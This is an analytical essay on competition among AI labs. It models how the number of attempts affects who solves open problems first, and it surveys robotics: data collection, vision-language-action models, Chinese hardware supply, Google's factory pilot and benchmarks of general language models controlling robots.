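A large lab can answer much of the argument from luck by making more attempts. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents on the fluid equations for about 88 hours. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that they produced about 130 billion tokens, and that OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. A month later, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that this was under 10% of the problems it had tried, which implies that it tried more than 3,700. At that rate, a university group that could afford to try only ten of them, chosen at random, would have solved fewer than one on average.

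The calculation for the fifty small groups also works for many attempts by one lab. It shows that ten times as many attempts help most when an idea is neither very easy nor nearly impossible:

| Chance per attempt | Small lab, 10 attempts | Large lab, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the small lab will nearly always find the idea too, though probably later. If the chance is 0.01%, both labs will probably fail.

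More attempts also make a lab's results steadier. By the Poisson formula, a lab that averages four important discoveries a year has only a 2% chance of a year with none, while a lab that averages 0.4 has a 67% chance. Over several years the larger lab will almost certainly be ahead, even if a smaller one sometimes reaches a particular idea first.

The advantage of making more attempts depends on the number of rivals. A lab that makes ten times as many attempts as its only rival will be first 10 times out of 11. It will be first only half the time against ten such rivals, which together make as many attempts as it does, or against one equal rival. Extra attempts can therefore keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of most followers without giving either a steady lead over the other, which fits the two results they published on the same day.

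The calculation fails when attempts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the approach a model favours can work. Ten thousand copies of the model, all taking that approach, still have at most a 30% chance of success. Two labs whose models favour unrelated approaches, each with a 30% chance of working, could have up to a 51% chance between them. A large lab can have its agents try different approaches, but they may still share blind spots from their training. Outside groups with different habits can then find something the lab has missed.

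Mathematics is also a favourable case because a computer can verify proofs cheaply, which lets a lab discard thousands of bad attempts. Testing a new way of training AI may need an expensive experiment on a very large model. If a rich lab can afford four of these experiments a year, each with a 25% chance of success, there is still a 32% chance that none of them works. Luck will therefore matter more for the largest AI experiments than for the mathematical problems of 2026.

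People outside the labs can also pay for AI attempts at open problems. On the same day as the two VP versus VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades by posting a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Aaronson reports that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can pay to use. But the labs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with internal models, so nobody outside could have paid for the same attempts. Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Impagliazzo, said in the AFP interview carried by The Standard that publishing a proof doesn't give other researchers equal access to the tools that produced it.

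## Shared and private advantages in robotics

A computer can check a proof by itself, but a person has to set up each test of a robot loading a dishwasher and unload the dishes afterward. Robot developers also have far less data than language-model developers, and they need machines as well as chips. A lab that leads in language models may therefore trail in robotics, and a company with cheap motors or thousands of working robots may have an advantage that rivals can't get from a paper.

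### Scarce data and slow tests

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody kept a similar record of how hands and motors move, and a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they gripped the lid. Developers therefore make much of their robot data themselves, usually by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a Scientific American interview with a roboticist, describes how a person may do a task hundreds of times this way before developers train a model on the recordings.

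Fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year recording the DROID dataset, released in 2024, which contains 350 hours of robot arms at work in 564 scenes. At that rate, they would need nearly 2,900 years to record a million hours.

Tests are also slow, because someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt, and robots overheat or break. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. Simulations are much faster, but researchers have to model the friction, weight and contact of every object accurately, and a model that works in simulation may still fail in a real room. Researchers also can't anticipate everything in a real room; one company's robot could walk on almost every surface but not on an unusually rough carpet.

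### From images to movement

Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia all use vision-language-action models, or VLAs, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. A VLA takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's current position, and produces a series of movements. π0, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024, works roughly like this:

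1. The robot sends the model its camera images, the angles of its joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. The model cuts each image into small squares and turns every square and every word into a list of numbers. A transformer that has already learned from images and text on the internet uses attention to link the word "cup" to the squares that show the cup.
3. A smaller network makes a plan of movement. It starts with random numbers and improves them in ten steps.
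4. The robot carries out some of the plan, takes new pictures and starts again.

Each of the ten steps uses the same formula:

new plan = old plan + 0.1 × correction

The network computes the correction from the current plan, the images and the instruction. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers for each moment of its plan. At 50 moments a second, one second of movement takes 700 numbers. Suppose the number that sets an elbow's angle starts at 0.9 and should be 0.3. If the network gives a correction of −0.6 each time and each step applies a tenth of it, the number falls by 0.06 a step and reaches 0.3 after ten steps.

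Developers train the network by adding random noise to the movements from human demonstrations and adjusting its weights until it removes the noise well.

The size of a VLA affects how quickly the robot can react. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and needs 73 milliseconds to plan a second of movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Google's RT-2, the first VLA, came in versions of up to 55 billion parameters, and the largest could send only one to three commands a second. Developers have mostly kept their models small since then. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, so they contain less knowledge than a frontier language model and are worse at planning long tasks.

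### What one robot can learn from another

A model can learn to recognise a cup, or to open a drawer before putting anything in it, from robots with different arms. The joint movements don't carry over, so developers often record how the gripper moved through space, and each robot's software calculates the joint movements needed to match. Developers can also train one model on several robots so that it learns how their bodies differ.

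Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project by Google DeepMind and many universities, provided the best early evidence that this works. The researchers converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories to a single format, which gave them over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. They trained an existing Google model, RT-1, on a mixture of the data and tested it in several of the laboratories. Pooling helped most where a laboratory had little data. There, the shared model's average success rate was about 50% higher than that of the method the laboratory had developed for its own robot. With plenty of data, the mixture didn't help RT-1 but did help a much larger model, which needed more compute.

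Physical Intelligence got a similar result with π0.5 in 2025. In the first stage of training, only 2.4% of the examples came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the internet. The model could still tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made some mistakes.

It is harder to tell how well a skill carries over to a particular new robot. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on three pairs of robot arms. It succeeded in 22% of trials on one pair and 3% on another, but they gave each pair different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

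### Open data and open models

Researchers have extended the early shared projects. Hugging Face launched LeRobot in 2024 to provide free software, a common format for recordings, and designs for cheap robot arms. A year later its team released SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, trained on fewer than 30,000 demonstrations that users had uploaded. The RoboDojo group has since written software that lets researchers train and test 30 robot models without adapting their data and code to each one.

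Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0 and π0.5 in 2025. Construction Physics notes that π0.5 is widely used but isn't the company's most advanced model. Physical Intelligence therefore seems to release its older models and keep the newest private, much as Meta does with language models.

Nvidia releases more of its work openly, which makes sense for a company that sells chips to everyone else. It released GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, in March 2025 and has updated it several times. In February 2026 it added DreamDojo, a world model that predicts what a robot's cameras would see if it made a certain movement, so a robot can practise inside these predictions. Nvidia trained DreamDojo on 44,000 hours of first-person video filmed by people, and released its weights and code, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*.

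Other groups get around the shortage of recordings with simulation. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, comes with more than 10,000 hours of simulated robot data covering over 200 tasks. The paper reports that such data can replace real recordings under controlled conditions. Ai2 has also trained robot models entirely in simulation and run them on real robots without further training.

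Private companies have collected much more. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video, and that more of this training raised the success rate on precise factory tasks from 20% to 80–90%. Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, has recorded over a million hours of people doing chores with hand-held grippers, according to *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk's report from a November 2026 robotics conference in Texas.

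| Data | Hours | How people made it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Steering real robot arms | Anyone |
| *Genie Sim 3.0* | Over 10,000 | Simulation | Anyone |
| Training video for DreamDojo | 44,000 | Filming people at work | Anyone can use the trained model |
| Training video for DYNA-2 | Over 1 million | Filming people at work | Dyna Robotics |
| Maniformer's recordings | Over 1 million | Doing chores with grippers and headsets | Buyers |

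Hours of data in different rows aren't equally useful. DROID records exactly what a robot did, while with film of a person, the forces must be estimated and the hand movements converted to gripper movements. Still, the largest private collections are so much bigger than the public ones that open developers would need a very efficient method to make up the difference.

### Will fleets of robots give a lasting lead?

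A company with many robots at work can also learn from their mistakes. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of work, a fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day will produce ten examples a day, while a fleet of ten will produce one every ten days. The company with the larger fleet soon has enough examples to train on. Its robots then work better, so it sells more of them and collects still more data. This cycle is the strongest argument that a lead in robotics can reinforce itself.

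Part of this loop already works on a small scale. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which learns from its own attempts and people's corrections as well as demonstrations. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

But today's fleets are probably too small to give anyone a large lead in data. Figure, a Californian company that makes both humanoids and the models that run them, reported that its robots worked for over 1,250 hours in eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. That is useful experience of one job, but Maniformer collected hundreds of times as many hours in under a year. Most data from the millions of older robots in factories would teach a model very little because, as Epoch AI notes, the large majority of industrial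 robots follow fixed scripts or a human operator.

Rivals can also buy data. Maniformer pays people about $12 for each usable hour, so a million hours costs it roughly $12 million in pay, plus equipment and checking. Anthropic spends $12 million on compute in about three hours. Several American start-ups told ChinaTalk that they buy Chinese data because they can't afford American data, which is generally better. If labs can buy most of what a robot model needs, data is a weaker private advantage than it looks, and the richest labs could catch up quickly. Companies with robot fleets would still have data on their own robots' failures, which nobody else can sell.

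One entrepreneur at the conference thought that simulation would put all the data-collection companies out of business within a year. That seems too soon, given how hard it is to simulate touch and friction.

### Factories, parts and prices

China's lead in making humanoid robots is much clearer than anyone's lead in controlling them. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, with just over 5,000 from AgiBot, about 4,200 from Unitree, and around 150 each from Tesla and Figure. Unitree itself reported shipping more than 5,500. These numbers measure manufacturing more than usefulness, since ChinaTalk reports that the main customers of Chinese hardware companies are researchers at universities and AI labs.

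Chinese companies also supply many of the parts inside other countries' robots. Some American firms assemble their machines at home but buy every component from China, while others design parts that Chinese factories make. One company told ChinaTalk that it would prefer an American or European supplier, but that suppliers outside China usually had worse products, higher prices and slower delivery. The rare-earth magnets in the motors are the hardest parts to replace, because Western factories can't make enough of them.

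This advantage also grows over time, because each order gives a Chinese factory more practice, which improves its parts and attracts more orders. A rival can't get that experience from open research. It would need factories, trained workers and enough customers to keep both busy while its parts were still worse.

The United States has tried to limit its dependence on Chinese robots. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission put new humanoids, four-legged robots and related parts on an import blacklist. Unitree has licences for all its current models, according to one of its sales staff, but the rule restricts future ones. Chinese robot makers will lose sales in America, their second-largest market, and American researchers may have to use older or more expensive robots.

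Cheap robots also help researchers outside the companies that make them. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at about $16,000 and the smaller R1 a year later at $5,900, prices that many university laboratories can afford. Advances in control software then spread more easily because thousands of groups already own a machine that can run them.

### Google's robots at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind mostly relies on other companies' robots. In 2025 it made its first Gemini Robotics model by adding physical movements to Gemini 2.0's outputs. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, could make a humanoid walk and crouch as well as use its arms. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* says the model could adapt to a new robot body in a few hours.

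Gemini Robotics 2 was still unreliable. In Google's own tests, summarised in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time.

On 10 November 2026, Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a pilot with Mercedes-Benz and the American robot maker Apptronik. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on live production lines in Hungary and Germany, moving metal brackets from bins into trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Google also tested the model on over 200 other tasks in the laboratory and reported success rates 30 to 100% higher than before.

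A 96% success rate may not be enough for a factory. If it applies to single parts, a robot would fill a tray of ten without a failure only about two times in three (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). Apollo 2 can correct some of its own mistakes, which would help. Figure's target at BMW was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. At that rate, a robot would fill the tray without a failure at least nine times in ten.

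Google used both private and shared resources. Gemini 4 Argon, one of its large general models, turned recordings of real scenes into thousands of simulated trials and helped researchers work out why tasks failed. Few robotics companies have a comparable model of their own, and only Google's robotics partners can use Gemini Robotics 2.5. But Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 used SharpaWave hands and that part of the training relied on 5,000 hours of touch data from China. ChinaTalk, in its account of Chinese hardware, calls Sharpa the clear leader in robot hands and says its top models cost $50,000 each.

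The five best-known developers have quite different strengths:

| Company | Main advantage | Evidence | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Large general models | 96% success in the Mercedes-Benz pilot | Access for partners |
| Tesla | Factories and money | Planned capacity of a million robots a year | Little so far |
| Figure | Its own robots and models together | Over 1,250 hours at BMW | Robots for selected customers |
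| Unitree | Low prices and volume | Over 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 | Robots for sale |
| Physical Intelligence | Models that work on many robots | π0.5 in unfamiliar homes | Weights of older models |

Tesla's number is a plan from January 2026. Elon Musk said that month that the company's Optimus robots were still in research and development and weren't doing much useful work in its factories. Figure raised about $1 billion in 2025, and Unitree raised roughly $900 million when it went public in 2026, so they aren't short of money either.

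### General language models take over the controls

Until this year most roboticists expected robots to need their own specially trained models, and in July 2026 the evidence supported them. On LIBERO, a common test with a robot arm, the best general language model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, while Ai2's specialised MolmoAct scored 86%. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks by sending commands to a controller that others had already trained.

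Robocurve, an independent tester, measured how often models could put a block in a bowl by controlling a robot directly. Claude Fable 5 had succeeded in 5% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, succeeded in 95%.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 25 November 2026) describes a broader test, in which nine general models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A separate controller kept the robot upright.

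Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. With partial credit, it scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. Astra did best on tasks that needed little grip. All nine models got full marks for steering through a warehouse, and Astra also got them on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. Those four tasks account for about 40 of its successes, so it completed about 21 of the other 60 attempts. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without using its fingers.

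General models have also overtaken specialised ones on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks:

| Date in 2026 | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Best of 30 specialised models | 8.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% |
| 1 December | Best specialised model, from Manifold AI | 36.1% |
| July, for comparison | Experts steering the robot by hand | 76.0% |

The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic, which ran the model at its highest effort setting. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) gives the figure for Manifold AI, a Chinese start-up. Specialised models also improved fourfold in five months. RoboDojo now ranks them separately from general models, partly because the two types succeed at different tasks. GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but badly on those that needed precision,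 where specialised models were stronger.

Robots' Last Exam, a test published on 28 November, used 16 long, complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. None of the nine models finished any job with a realistic robot body, though Fable 5.2 finished five when it could move a pair of free-floating grippers, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks, or 57.5%. At that rate, it would finish a job made of five such tasks only about 6% of the time (0.575^5), even if nothing went wrong between tasks.

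### Speed, cost and what carries over

A cup that rolls off a table one metre high hits the floor in under half a second. π0 could start to react in that time, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes pauses for several seconds to reason. When Robocurve had Claude Opus 5 put a block in a bowl covered by paper, the task took seven minutes, while a specialised model needed seven seconds. A general model also runs in a distant data centre, so the robot may stop if it loses its internet connection.

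Better control software can remove some of this delay. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright, first with ordinary controls and then with tools that OpenAI's Codex helped build. The tools let Astra send several commands at once. Astra's successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from $164 to about $13. Astra still worked very slowly, at a cost of roughly $190 an hour.

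OpenAI has the top score on the humanoid test, although it dissolved its robotics team this autumn. If general models keep improving at robotics, the best language-model labs could lead in robot control without owning many robots. The lead would then depend largely on compute, and lags behind the leading labs in robotics might resemble those in language models. Companies that had spent years collecting robot data would lose some of their advantage, though they might keep it in tasks that need speed and a delicate touch.

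Robot makers could rent this ability as easily as anyone else. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has shown videos of its humanoids painting with the help of models such as GPT-6. He says they can also play chess and had no special training for either task. Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение* reports that Wang now sees the main problem as the "last millimetre", the small mismatch between the action a model plans and what the robot does. He expects the industry to solve it within one or two years. A company like Unitree gets the best available model without paying to train it, but the supplier could cut off its access.

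The two approaches may merge. Google already combines a large model that plans with a faster one that moves the arms. Developers could also use a general model to produce demonstrations to train a small one that fits on the robot, which would be another form of distillation. A useful skill might then spread from one lab to many robots within months.

### Why nobody knows the lag in months

No public test gives a reliable lag in months between open and closed robot models, mainly because outsiders can't test most of the best closed ones. Understanding Robots points out that almost all the American models on RoboDojo come from organisations such as Ai2 and Nvidia that have reasons to publish. Generalist, Skild and Dyna Robotics have shown impressive videos of their models but no systematic results from independent testers. On RoboDojo's real robots, π0.5 ranked first in July 2026 with 23 successes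 in 180 trials, more than a year after its introduction. That could mean open models are as good as closed ones, or only that the better closed models weren't tested.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt so far at a fair comparison of models on real robots. People at seven universities chose any task they liked and ran two models on it, one after the other, without knowing which was which. All used the robot arm from the DROID project. The researchers turned 612 such comparisons into a ranking, correcting for the difficulty of each task.

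*China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI took first place in the ranking in June 2026 and said it was the first Chinese company to do so. MGR Online's *แซงหน้า Nvidia! สตาร์ตอัปจีนคว้าอันดับ 1 หุ่นยนต์ระดับโลก ท่ามกลางศึกเทคโนโลยีเดือด* gives its score as 1,924, against 1,881 for an Nvidia model that was two days old. If the scores work like chess ratings, Spirit AI's model would beat Nvidia's about 56% of the time, a very small lead.

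First place on one test is also a poor guide to results on the next. In January 2026, Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026) announced that the company's earlier model, Spirit v1.5, had come first on RoboChallenge, another test with real robots. In July, the same model succeeded in one of 180 trials on RoboDojo's real-robot test. The RoboDojo team had trained the model on the team's own data, perhaps with unsuitable settings, but a language model would be unlikely to fall that far between two general tests.

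An index that combines many tests could help. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, has one that rates models by their odds of beating π0. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best model's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year, and that general language models now hold the top two places. But the index depends on the tests it combines, so it can't rank a model that only its developer has tried.

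To measure a lag properly, a tester would need private tasks and prompt tests of each new release, as with language models, and would also have to:

- run open and closed models on the same robots
- give every developer the same amount of data and time to adapt its model to those robots
- record speed, cost and human help as well as success.

Companies wouldn't have to hand over their weights, because models can run on remote servers and send commands to the robot over the internet, as they do in RoboArena. The number of trials is a bigger obstacle. To tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence, a tester needs about 350 trials of each model. At Pantograph's pace, six robots could compare two models in about a week, so a small institute could do this for the ten or so most important releases a year.

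A measure of this kind is already possible for general models. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after GPT-6 Astra and beat its score of 46.1 on the Artificial Analysis humanoid test. All nine models in that test were closed. If open-weight models follow about seven months behind, as they recently have elsewhere, one should pass 46.1 by about April 2027.

### Which view fits robotics?

Until the summer of 2026, robot software best fitted the view that progress comes from many sources. Universities and rival companies pooled their data, small start-ups took first place from Nvidia, and an open model from 2025 could still top a ranking a year later. But nearly all of those models failed most of the time, so the leaders had little advantage to protect.

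The evidence since September fits the compute view better. The largest gains came from general models that their developers had trained at enormous cost, mostly for other purposes, and that outperformed specialised robot systems within weeks. These models are still too slow and expensive for factories. If a small model trained on robot data is still the better choice for most paid work at the end of 2027, compute will have mattered less than this autumn's results suggest.

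The view that a lead reinforces itself has the most support in hardware. China's factories improve with every order, and new training methods can't replace a magnet supplier. A country could therefore lead in robot models and still depend on a rival for the robots. The American import rule will test how long China's advantage lasts. If companies outside China can supply motors and robot hands at similar prices within a few years of the rule, production experience was easier to copy than it now appears.
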